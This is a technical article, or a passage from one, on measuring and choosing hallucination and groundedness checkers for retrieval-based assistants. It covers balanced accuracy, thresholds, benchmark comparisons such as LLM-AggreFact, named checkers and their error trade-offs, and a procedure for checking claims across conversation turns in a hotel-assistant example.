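When two checkers are tested on the same items, some are usually hard for both, so a paired test is often more sensitive than an unpaired one. *MiniCheck* uses a paired bootstrap, which draws 1,000 random samples of the test items, with repeats allowed, and compares both checkers on each sample. This requires each checker's verdict on every item, so developers need to keep the verdicts as well as the totals.

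The simple formula can make a score look too precise because it treats every claim as independent, but claims from one answer often share a document and fail together. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole conversations or documents instead of single claims.

The formula also fails at the extremes. If a checker catches all 50 ungrounded claims, the estimated error in its sensitivity is zero, even though a checker that misses 5% of ungrounded claims would catch all 50 about 8% of the time. Brodersen and colleagues' posterior distribution avoids this problem because it gives a range of plausible values even after a perfect result.

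### One score, different errors

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so two checkers can have the same score but make very different errors. If 50 of 1,000 claims are ungrounded (a base rate of 5%), a checker with 70% sensitivity and 100% specificity catches 35 of the 50 and raises no false alarms. A checker with 100% sensitivity and 70% specificity catches all 50 but raises 285 false alarms. Both have a balanced accuracy of 85%, but a hotel that blocks flagged answers would probably find the second unusable.

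*From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on Youden's J in medicine, makes the same point about patients. A missed case is especially serious when delayed treatment affects the course of the disease, while a false alarm uses resources that sick patients need. According to the article, choosing between these errors is a clinical decision rather than a statistical one. Similarly, a law firm may accept many false alarms to catch one invented duty, while a hotel may not want false alarms to block good answers about breakfast.

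Opitz suggests two remedies. The simpler one is to report the recall for each class, which for a grounding check means giving sensitivity and specificity alongside their average. The other is to use the geometric mean, √(sensitivity × specificity), which is lower than the average when the two differ. A checker with 85% on both scores 85%, while one with 70% and 100% scores about 84%. This difference is too small for the geometric mean to replace reporting both figures.

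### Thresholds and ROC AUC

Many checkers score each claim, and a threshold turns the score into a flag or a pass. Balanced accuracy measures a checker at one threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold can make a good checker look bad.

In *MiniCheck*'s tests, the older checker SummaC-CV averaged 62.1% with the threshold fixed at the middle of its range, and 71.3% with a threshold tuned on separate data for each dataset. It scored lower than three other older checkers (DAE, QAFactEval and SummaC-ZS) when all four used fixed thresholds, but higher when all four used tuned ones. MiniCheck-FT5 gained only 0.4 points from tuning.

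A fixed threshold gives a better idea of how a checker will perform on new, unlabelled material, while a tuned one shows how it could perform after a developer has labelled some data. Laban and colleagues tuned a threshold for each dataset, but *MiniCheck*'s main results use a fixed threshold, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and J is the vertical distance from a point on the curve to the diagonal that represents guessing. The area is the chance that a random ungrounded claim gets a more suspicious score than a random grounded one, with ties counting as half. Like balanced accuracy, it doesn't depend on the base rate.

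In Laban and colleagues' benchmark, ROC AUC and balanced accuracy ranked all eight checkers in the same order overall, though the gaps between some of them differed. SummaC-ZS led the checker QuestEval by 2.7 points on balanced accuracy but only 0.7 on ROC AUC, which suggests that much of the lead came from how well the tuned thresholds worked on new data. On Collot and colleagues' own datasets, J correlated at 0.88 with ROC AUC and 0.56 with F1.

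ROC AUC helps early on, when a developer wants to know whether a checker's scores contain any useful information. But it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all grounded claims. It also adds nothing if a judge answers only yes or no, because the curve is then two straight lines that meet at a single point, and the area under them equals the balanced accuracy. A hotel has to run its filter at one threshold, so the balanced accuracy at that threshold is usually more relevant.

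### When the base rate does matter

Balanced accuracy is independent of the base rate only if the difficulty of the claims within each class stays the same. Suppose a checker catches 95% of crude ungrounded claims and 60% of subtle ones, and passes 90% of grounded claims. If half the ungrounded claims in the test set are crude, its balanced accuracy is about 84%. If only a tenth of the current assistant's ungrounded claims are crude, the same checker's balanced accuracy in use is about 77%.

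Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of stomach biopsies for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, notes that sensitivity also depends on how severe the disease is.

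If a developer adds answers from a weaker model to a test set, that model's ungrounded claims may be easier to catch. Reporting sensitivity separately for each source of ungrounded claims would show whether they are.

### Averaging over datasets

If all the claims are pooled, a checker can gain points just by recognising which dataset a claim comes from. Averaging the datasets' scores, as LLM-AggreFact does, prevents this.

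A checker could flag every claim in REVEAL, where 77% are ungrounded, and pass every claim in RAGTruth, where 8% are. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on each dataset because it wouldn't distinguish grounded from ungrounded claims within either. But on the pooled claims, it would flag 51% of the ungrounded ones and pass 97% of the grounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 74%.

The simple average can be a poor predictor of how a checker will perform on a particular kind of document. Bergeron and colleagues' checker, HalluGuard, averages 75.7% over eleven datasets, but its scores range from 60.0% on ExpertQA to 89.3% on REVEAL.

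Some datasets also affect the ranking much more than others. In Bergeron and colleagues' comparison, two very small models performed no better than guessing overall. The other 16 all scored between 57.5% and 60.9% on ExpertQA, but between 68.9% and 83.0% on WiCE. WiCE can therefore shift one of these models' averages by up to 1.3 points relative to another's, while ExpertQA, a much larger dataset, can shift it by only 0.3.

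Small differences in the average mean little. If each of eleven datasets had a 95% interval of ± 4 points, the interval for their average would be about ± 1.2 points. The top three models in the comparison differed by less than that, averaging 77.6%, 77.4% and 77.2%. On RAGTruth alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.1% and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 84.0%, although MiniCheck had the slightly higher average.

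## Choosing a checker

A developer with a labelled test set can run several checkers on it and compare their errors. Checkers range from classifiers with a few hundred million parameters to the largest commercial models. Their prices differ by a factor of hundreds, but the better checkers' average scores differ by only a few points. The choice therefore depends mostly on how fast the check must be, how long the product's documents are and which errors do the most harm.

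### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a small model that reads a passage and a claim together and gives three scores, one each for entailment (E), neutral (N) and contradiction (C). A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(s_E) / (exp(s_E) + exp(s_N) + exp(s_C))

Suppose a checker compares the claim "Breakfast is included" with the hotel's cancellation page and gives scores of 0.5 for entailment, 2.0 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. The probability of entailment is then about 18%, so a checker with a threshold of 50% flags the claim.

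These classifiers were trained mostly on short texts, so older checkers run them on many short pairs of passages. SummaC-ZS compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the document, keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. This is fast, but it can't combine information from two document sentences, which is necessary to check the hotel's deadline.

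Entailment classifiers are still useful as one part of a larger checker. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested a checker in which an open-weight language model splits each answer into sentences and a classifier labels each one. It measured whether the checker's scores fell as the answers became less accurate, and it calls the checker an attractive alternative to a pipeline built on the commercial model GPT-4o-mini.

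### MiniCheck's training recipe

*MiniCheck* kept the small model and changed the training data. Its training examples require the model to check every fact in a claim and combine information from multiple sentences. *MiniCheck* created these examples in two ways, the first of which starts from a claim written by a person.

For example, GPT-3.5 splits the claim "Members can cancel free until 15:00 on Wednesday and pay €20 for late check-out" into its two facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the late check-out price, these could be "Late check-out costs €35" and "Members get €15 off late check-out." For the deadline, they could be the 48-hour rule and the time and day of check-in. GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all four sentences without stating either fact.

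To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes a new document with one of the four sentences left out. If it omits the members' discount, the document no longer supports the price, but it still supports the deadline. GPT-4 also checks that the missing fact can't be worked out from the rest of its pair and the claim's other facts. The recipe then makes a smaller claim from every combination of facts and pairs each one with both documents.

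| Claim | Full document | Document without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Members can cancel free until 15:00 on Wednesday | Supported | Supported |
| Members pay €20 for late check-out | Supported | Unsupported |
| Both | Supported | Unsupported |

The same claim appears with both labels, so the model can't learn to predict the label from the claim's wording alone. The two documents also cover nearly the same subject, so overlapping vocabulary is a poor predictor of the label.

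The second method starts from real documents, because invented ones may not resemble the texts a checker will be used on. It cuts a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. It then deletes the chunk's sentences one at a time and has a model check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also tests each summary against the other two chunks, which may support parts of it indirectly. About 65% of the resulting examples are unsupported, compared with 42% from the first method.

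Together, the two methods produced only about 14,000 examples. *MiniCheck* added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset, and used them all to train MiniCheck-FT5, a version of Flan-T5-Large with 770 million parameters. Its average balanced accuracy on the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. The $0.24 is based on renting a GPU at $0.80 an hour, which implies a run of about 18 minutes.

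The performance seems to come mostly from the training data. The same Flan-T5 model trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, without the 14,000 new ones, scored 61.4%. AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker, had 4.7 million training examples and scored 70.4%. Further training on the new examples raised its score to 72.7%.

These results are from 2024, and both models are now well behind the best, but their training method is still influential. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, Bespoke Labs used synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B to train a larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which ranked first when the leaderboard opened. MiniCheck's own models were trained only on English data and don't explain their verdicts.

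### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the evidence, the answer and an instruction such as "Check if the answer is fully supported by the document." It is the easiest checker to start with because it needs no training, and a developer can change how it treats inference or common knowledge by editing a sentence in the instruction.

The wording of the prompt needs testing too. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tried four prompt templates on each of nine judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters and chose the best template using training data. Qwen3.5-9B was the strongest judge on all three datasets, but its ROC AUC ranged from 0.786 to 0.909 across them. A developer can also ask the same judge several times and average the verdicts, or use several judges. Google DeepMind (2024) combined different judges for its FACTS Grounding benchmark to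 limit any bias towards a judge's own model family.

Cost is the main objection to LLM judges. MiniCheck, the paper that introduced LLM-AggreFact, estimates that checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it, because a long response needs many calls.

A newer kind of model, called a decision model, avoids some of this cost. It takes the claim, the evidence and a fixed list of possible answers, and returns one of those answers with a probability. Because it doesn't generate text, its output doesn't need to be parsed.

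*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared one such model, TypeSafe's Jev, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data, 45 from each dataset.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Ungrounded claims passed | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Grounded claims flagged | 18% | 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

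The difference in balanced accuracy between Astra and Jev is well within the margin of error, which runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's. Astra is stricter: it passes fewer ungrounded claims, a statistically significant difference, but raises more false alarms (the false alarm rates follow from the paper's totals).

A hotel that checks 100,000 claims a month would pay about $5 for Jev or $890 for Astra. Both are small compared with the cost of one serious dispute with a guest, so the error rates may matter more than the price. A company with a thousand times the traffic would probably choose based on price.

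One compromise is to let the cheap model handle the claims it is confident about and send the rest to Astra, the more expensive model. This scored 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random did about as well, so most of the saving came from using Astra less often. Routing by confidence also passed 19.2% of ungrounded claims, more than Astra did alone.

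### Judges that reason first

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In principle, this helps with claims that take several steps to check, such as the hotel's deadline. It also lets a reviewer read the reasoning. But it takes longer, because a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

HalluGuard, a reasoning checker from 2025, has 4 billion parameters and was trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model. To build its training data, Bergeron and colleagues filtered 250,000 web pages down to 86,024. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a report or a dialogue, and wrote one claim about it. Half the claims were grounded in the page, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added information that wasn't on it.

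Two models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. In each pair of responses, the larger model's counted as the good one and the smaller model's as the bad one. Bergeron and colleagues dropped a pair if the larger model's verdict didn't match the claim's intended label, or if either of two other models didn't prefer the larger model's response. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the remaining 75,360 pairs to favour the good responses. The finished checker reasons, gives a verdict and then writes a justification that cites the document.

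HalluGuard averaged 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact, 1.9 points higher than Qwen3-4B without the extra training. Qwen3-32B, the model HalluGuard learned from, averaged 77.6%. Nearly all of HalluGuard's gain over Qwen3-4B came from two datasets, WiCE (up 11.2 points) and ClaimVerify (up 8.8). On RAGTruth, the closest match to a hotel assistant, the score rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%, and on AggreFact-CNN it fell by 3.8 points. So a developer who doesn't need the justifications might get similar results on retrieved documents from Qwen3-4B with a good prompt.

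It is less clear how much the reasoning itself helps. Do Rosario and Atef also ran GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning effort set to high. Its balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and its cost rose to $10.70 per 1,000 claims. This was a weak test of reasoning, though, because even at the high setting the model typically used only 21 tokens of internal reasoning per claim, and the prompt prohibited reasoning in the output.

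IBM's Granite Guardian lets the developer choose whether the model answers at once or writes out its reasoning first. In either mode, it returns "yes" if a text meets a given criterion and "no" otherwise. *GraniteGuardian*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for running the model, warns that the reasoning mode is slower and produces longer output. The latest version, Granite Guardian 4.1, has 8 billion parameters, and LLM Reference, a model directory, gives its release date as 29 April 2026.

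The previous version, Granite Guardian 3.3, averaged 76.5% on LLM-AggreFact and 82.2% on RAGTruth in Bergeron and colleagues' comparison. *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the model card, lists groundedness among the abilities that the new version maintained rather than improved. Balanced accuracy at detecting invented details in tool calls rose from 74% to 79% without reasoning, and on one test of custom criteria it rose from 46% to 84%. The gain on custom criteria could matter for grounding, because a team could write its own rule about inferences or hedged claims as a criterion. But the team would have to test whether the model applies that rule correctly, because a test of, say, formatting and length instructions wouldn't show this.

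### Judges that answer in one word

Luna-2, from the company Galileo, takes the opposite approach to a reasoning judge. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and the documents, and ends by asking for "true" or "false". A language model normally scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Luna-2 reads only the scores for those two words and turns them into a probability:

P(true) = exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false))

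This takes one pass through the model and generates no text. Galileo trains an add-on, about 3% of the size of the main model, for each kind of check. One copy of the main model can then run hundreds of different checks, such as those for ungrounded answers or leaked personal data.

*Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) reports that its checker takes about 150 milliseconds to run a check with 1,250 input tokens, while GPT-4.1 takes about 3 seconds. A thousand checks cost about $0.01. For GPT-4.1, the paper gives $2.00 in the text but $3.60 in a table, both hundreds of times higher.

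On about 5,000 answers, Luna-2 had an F1 of 0.95, while GPT-4.1 had 0.96 when it reasoned through each answer three times and averaged the verdicts. The same small model as Luna-2, without Galileo's training, had 0.43. These scores are hard to interpret because about 88% of the answers were grounded and the paper doesn't specify which class its F1 counts as positive. If the positive class is "grounded", a checker that passed every answer would score about 0.94.

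Goel and colleagues trained seven versions of the checker on different base models, and three of them had a precision of 0.87, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.93. A checker that flags nothing would have almost exactly those figures if grounded answers were the positive class and made up about 87% of the test set, which suggests that this is how the scores were calculated. On that reading, the main version, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96, catches only about half of the ungrounded answers, and its balanced accuracy is a little over 70%. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity before relying on the headline figure.

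### Marking the unsupported words

The checkers above give one verdict on each claim or answer. A span tagger instead marks the words that lack support. It processes the evidence, question and answer together and estimates the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported. The software flags tokens above a threshold and joins adjacent flagged tokens into a highlighted span.

In the hotel reply, a good tagger would highlight "Breakfast is included". If the reply had given the deadline as Thursday, the tagger would ideally highlight only "Thursday". Such highlighting makes a reviewer's job much easier and locates the error without a separate step to extract claims.

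The training data has to be marked at the same level of detail. Annotators marked *RAGTruth* by hand, but researchers can also generate marked examples automatically. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes RIPA, a tagger trained on synthetic examples made by shuffling facts and by corrupting only part of a text. The labels in such examples are exact because the changed words are known, but the examples have the same weaknesses as other inserted errors.

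Sometimes there is no single right span. If an answer says that late check-out costs members €35, the mistake could be "members" or "€35". Annotators agreed less on marked passages in *RAGTruth* than on whole answers, so a tagger's exact boundaries deserve less trust than the flag itself. Taggers also can't mark a condition that the answer left out. "You can cancel free" may be ungrounded because it omits the deadline, even though every word in it appears in the hotel's rules.

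### Long documents

A hotel's policies may fill two pages, but a contract or a clinical report can exceed what a small checker can read at once. The usual solution is to cut the document into chunks, check the claim against each one and keep the highest support score:

score(D, c) = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

Dⱼ is the j-th chunk, and the claim passes if any chunk supports it. This works well when one paragraph contains all the evidence, and the supporting chunk also shows a reviewer where to look.

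As with separate documents, a correct claim such as the hotel's deadline fails the check if its evidence is spread over two chunks. Overlapping chunks help only when the pieces of evidence are close together. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, doesn't test evidence that is far apart or in separate documents, so a high score there is weak evidence that a checker can handle this problem.

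Chunking can also let a false claim through. Suppose page 1 says guests can cancel for free until 48 hours before check-in, and page 12 says this doesn't apply to discounted rates. The checker may pass the claim that a guest with a discounted rate can cancel for free, because it sees page 1 without the exception.

Taking the highest score also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly finding support for an ungrounded claim in each irrelevant chunk, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 10% for 10 chunks and 39% for 50. A threshold that works on short documents may therefore be too lenient on long ones.

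A better method for most assistants is to find the few chunks most relevant to the claim, join them in their original order and check the claim once against the combined text. The checker can then use the 48-hour rule and the check-in time together, with fewer irrelevant passages to process. This still depends on the search finding every necessary chunk, including any exceptions.

A checker with a long context window (the most text it can read at once) avoids the search but may be slow. On a fast graphics processor, Luna-2's smaller version takes about 0.1 seconds to check 2,000 tokens and 6 seconds to check 100,000. On an older processor, checking 100,000 tokens takes 20 seconds, which is too long for a live chat.

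Accuracy may fall with document length as well. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a commercial decision model on all of LLM-AggreFact. The model's balanced accuracy was 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 or more. The two groups contain different mixes of datasets, so length may not explain the whole gap.

Their own system, GauntletScore, fell less, from 81.0% to 77.4%. It breaks each claim into parts and checks each part with more than one model. On AggreFact-CNN, which uses multi-sentence summaries of full news articles as claims, it caught 33 of the 57 ungrounded summaries, while the decision model caught 21. It also raised about 12 more false alarms among the 501 grounded summaries. Typical errors that only GauntletScore caught were a wrong time or two sides swapped in an otherwise accurate summary. *MiniCheck* found that splitting claims makes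 little difference on average, but this result suggests that it is worth trying when each claim is a paragraph long.

### The best current scores

As of 15 November 2026, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max had the highest published average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, at 79.5%. Decision models held the top five places. The table gives the scores that Hobbs and Hinson collected from the leaderboard, along with their own result.

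| System | Company | Average | RAGTruth | WiCE | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% | 90.5% | 87.1% | 67.6% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 67.3% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 67.2% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% | 89.2% | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | 79.5% | 87.8% | 81.9% | 76.5% |

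GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max are tied, since GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 points is small compared with its 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they tested it carefully. They fixed the system before the test, ran every claim once and published the predictions. They also tested one of its three component models, a general-purpose frontier model, by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6% and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference that could be chance. The full system's main advantage over the single model may be its record of how it reached each verdict.

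Progress since 2024 has been slower than the improvement in language models generally. On the ten datasets that *MiniCheck* used, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, 3.7 points above MiniCheck-FT5. About two fifths of that gain comes from WiCE. On AggreFact-CNN, nimble-v4-max scores 2.3 points lower than MiniCheck-FT5. Wrong and ambiguous labels in the benchmark probably hold the scores down. On ExpertQA, all the systems in the table score between 59% and 61%, hardly better than MiniCheck-FT5's 59%.

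The leaders also have different error rates, which their averages don't show. The next table uses Hobbs and Hinson's sample to estimate how two of GauntletScore's component models would handle 1,000 of the hotel's claims, 50 of them ungrounded.

| | Decision model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| Sensitivity | 67.8% | 79.5% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 79.7% |
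| Ungrounded claims caught | 34 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 193 |

The frontier model catches six more ungrounded claims than the decision model but raises 93 more false alarms. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, the frontier model was also the stricter of the two. A hotel that blocks flagged answers would probably prefer the decision model, despite its lower score.

Scores can change a good deal with the sample and the prompt. Jev scored 78.7% on the leaderboard but 73.3% in Do Rosario and Atef's test, which used a small sample from the development data. Some comparisons also measure something other than grounding. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared several detectors on six applications but counted any incorrect response as a hallucination. A grounded answer based on an outdated document would count as an error, so the ranking may not carry over to grounding.

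### Prices and dates

An average score can hide a checker's weaknesses. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, for example, did worse than guessing on claims about prices and arithmetic. Paladin-mini, Qualifire's own checker, handles those claims well but is weaker on dates. It has 3.8 billion parameters and is based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Ivry and Nahum trained it on 23,000 examples, some public and some synthetic. The table compares the two checkers' balanced accuracy.

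| Test | Paladin-mini | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|
| General claims | 92.0% | 84.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| Prices and arithmetic | 96.0% | 46.0% |
| Times and dates | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| Average of eight LLM-AggreFact datasets | 73.1% | 77.7% |

The hotel's answers involve both late check-out prices and cancellation deadlines, so neither checker is clearly the better choice.

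Qualifire made both the checker and the first four tests, so those tests may favour its checker. Paladin-mini's scores, in the last row, may be too high. Ivry and Nahum's list of public training sources includes AggreFact, TofuEval and FactCheck-GPT, which are also among the eight test datasets. The list also includes Qualifire's own benchmark, and they don't explain how they kept training and test examples apart. Paladin-mini still trails Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B by 4.6 points on the public datasets.

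The paper also gives two different overall averages for Paladin-mini. The 91.8% in one table is the average of Qualifire's four tests, although it is labeled as covering all the tests. The 79.3% in another is the average of all twelve. Paladin-mini leads Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B by 13.6 points on the first average and 1.4 on the second. Without the prices test, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would lead by about 3 points on the remaining eleven.

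Adding a separate check for numbers might fix this, but a crude check can reject more grounded claims than ungrounded ones. GauntletScore's rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, caught 29 ungrounded claims but wrongly rejected 107 grounded ones. A rule like this could reject the hotel's correct deadline, because "Wednesday 6 May" doesn't appear in the evidence. A program that redoes the calculation would be safer, though it has to identify which calculation the answer depends on.

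### Matching a checker to the product

It makes sense for most teams to test two or three checkers that meet their product's limits on delay and cost, using their own labelled answers. The table gives suggested starting points.

| Main requirement | Checker to try first | Reason | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict before the user sees the answer | Luna-2 or Paladin-mini | Reported delays of 150 and 70 milliseconds | Luna-2 may miss about half of ungrounded answers; Paladin-mini is weaker on dates |
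| Low cost at high volume | MiniCheck-FT5 or Jev | About 2 to 5 cents per 1,000 claims | Jev passed 23% of ungrounded claims |
| Few missed errors | A frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra | Caught 86% of ungrounded claims | Flagged 27% of grounded claims; costs about $9 per 1,000 |
| Long documents | HalluGuard or Paladin-mini | Base models read about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens | Slower, and possibly less accurate, on long texts |
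| A written explanation | HalluGuard, or Granite Guardian 4.1 with reasoning on | Both write out their reasoning | Longer delay |
| The exact unsupported words | A span tagger | Highlights the error within the sentence | Can't mark omissions |
| Errors in prices and sums | Paladin-mini, with a program to redo the arithmetic | 96% on Qualifire's test | The maker wrote the test |
| Errors in dates | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 90% on Qualifire's test | 46% on prices and arithmetic |
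| One wrong detail in a long summary | A checker run on each sentence separately | GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 such summaries, against 21 for a single model | More calls and more false alarms |

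## Checking an answer that depends on earlier turns

After the hotel assistant's first reply, the guest writes, "Make it Saturday instead. How much is late check-out?" The assistant answers, "Late check-out is €20. The free-cancellation deadline is still Wednesday at 15:00. Breakfast is included, as I said."

The price is grounded in both the system prompt, which gives the members' price, and the previous message, where the guest mentioned being a member.

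The Wednesday deadline was right one turn ago, but the guest now plans to arrive on Saturday 9 May, so free cancellation ends at 15:00 on Thursday 7 May. Here the mistake only gives the guest one day less to decide. If the guest had moved the arrival earlier, to Thursday 7 May, the deadline would be Tuesday, and anyone who relied on "still Wednesday" could end up paying.

The breakfast claim has no more support than before, because the assistant itself wrote the sentence in the conversation that now seems to support it.

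### What makes later turns harder

"Make it Saturday" is unclear without the previous message, which shows that "it" is the arrival date. Follow-ups like this are common. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify messages from real conversations. They found that 36.4% were largely self-contained and the rest needed something from an earlier turn.

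The evidence for one claim can also be spread across the context. To work out the new deadline, a checker needs the 48-hour rule from the document, the check-in time from the system prompt, the original date from the guest's first message (to know which Saturday is meant) and the change from the second message.

A transcript keeps its earlier turns, so a fact stays in the text even after a later turn replaces it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined the internal states of eight models and found that the old and new values of a detail could both remain accessible after an update. The model must therefore select the value that applies, and so must a checker reading the same transcript.

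Facts often go out of date without anyone saying so. When the guest changed the arrival date, the cancellation deadline changed too, though the guest never mentioned cancellation. *STALE* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice such implicit changes. Each of its cases has only one pair of conflicting facts, and the paper acknowledges that real conversations can involve repeated updates and changes that affect several facts.

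Earlier mistakes make checking harder because they look like evidence. They can also mislead the model writing the answers, an effect Huang and colleagues call "context pollution". In one of their examples, a user asks for code that uses a method called UMAP and later asks for t-SNE instead. The model carries over a UMAP setting from its old answer, which introduces a bug. It writes correct code when the old answer is left out of the context.

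*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the effect formally, for tasks that a user reveals bit by bit:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

U is everything the user has said so far, and A is the assistant's earlier answers. On average, the model is less likely to be right when it can read A, because A contains interpretations that the user has since corrected. The inequality applies to writing answers, but a checker that reads A could plausibly be misled the same way.

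Finally, rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes many tokens when the conversation is long. If each turn adds 500 tokens, checking n turns this way takes 500 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. For 20 turns, that is 105,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if the checker reads only the latest turn each time.

### A procedure for turn t

It helps to keep a running record of the evidence instead of handing the checker a raw transcript. At turn t, the evidence is:

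Eₜ = (S + Dₜ + Tₜ + Uₜ) − Rₜ

S is the system prompt. Dₜ and Tₜ are the documents and tool results that the model had received by the time it wrote answer t, and Uₜ is what the user had said by then. Rₜ is the set of facts that later information has replaced. Eₜ doesn't include the assistant's earlier answers. The software keeps them on a separate list, which it uses to work out references and to check claims about what the assistant said.

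The next steps, in order, are to collect the evidence up to t, label who said what, mark replaced facts, rewrite the answer so it stands alone, check each claim, and store the verdicts. After the guest's second message, the record would look like this.

| Statement | Source | Turn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in is at 15:00 | System prompt | Start | In force |
| Late check-out costs €20 for members, €35 for others | System prompt | Start | In force |
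| Cancellation is free until 48 hours before check-in | Document | 1 | In force |
| The guest is a member | User | 1 | In force |
| The guest arrives on Friday 8 May | User | 1 | Replaced in turn 2 |
| The guest arrives on Saturday 9 May | User | 2 | In force |
| The deadline is 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May | Assistant | 1 | Passed in turn 1, based on the Friday arrival |
| Breakfast is included | Assistant | 1 | Failed in turn 1 |

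Replaced facts stay in the record because the assistant may refer to them correctly, as in "your deadline was Wednesday before you changed the date". *StateWise* (2026), which trains models to follow rules that change during a conversation, uses a similar format. Its model begins each reply with a block that lists the active and revoked rules.

Always using the latest mention is simpler but causes mistakes. If the guest adds, "My sister is arriving on Sunday", Sunday shouldn't replace Saturday. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes tests in which the earlier value is still correct and the later mention has no authority, so a system that always prefers the latest value can't score well. A requested change may also not go through. If the hotel's booking tool returns "no rooms on Saturday", the guest is still arriving on Friday and the Wednesday deadline stands. Where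 such a tool exists, the software should wait for its result before marking the old date as replaced.

Next comes the rewriting step, which turns the new answer into four claims.

| Text of the answer | Claim to check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Late check-out is €20." | Late check-out costs this guest €20. | Grounded |
| "The free-cancellation deadline is still Wednesday at 15:00." | For arrival on Saturday 9 May, free cancellation ends at 15:00 on Wednesday 6 May. | Ungrounded |
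| "Breakfast is included" | This guest's booking includes breakfast. | Ungrounded |
| "as I said" | The assistant said earlier that breakfast is included. | Grounded |

Marking replaced facts comes first because the rewriter needs the updated record. If it takes the date from turn 1 and writes "For arrival on Friday 8 May", the statement of the outdated deadline becomes true and passes. A rewrite that omits the arrival date, "This guest can cancel free until Wednesday", could also pass, because a guest who can cancel until Thursday can also cancel until Wednesday.

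Storing the verdicts prevents a failed claim from supporting a later one, but a stored failure shouldn't count as proof that the claim is false. If a tool returns the hotel's breakfast policy in turn 4 and the policy covers this guest's rate, the claim that failed earlier is grounded from then on. A false alarm in turn 1 also does no lasting harm under this rule, because a later claim can still pass on the original evidence.

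Claims that passed an earlier check are a harder case. It seems safer to store each one with a list of the facts it relied on, and to check it against those facts again whenever the assistant repeats it, than to add it to the evidence. Adding it would save the work of checking it again, but the claim may no longer be true. The claim about the Wednesday deadline passed its check in turn 1 and was wrong by turn 2. The checker also makes mistakes. If it catches 80% of invented claims, the other 20% would become evidence, and every repetition of them would pass.

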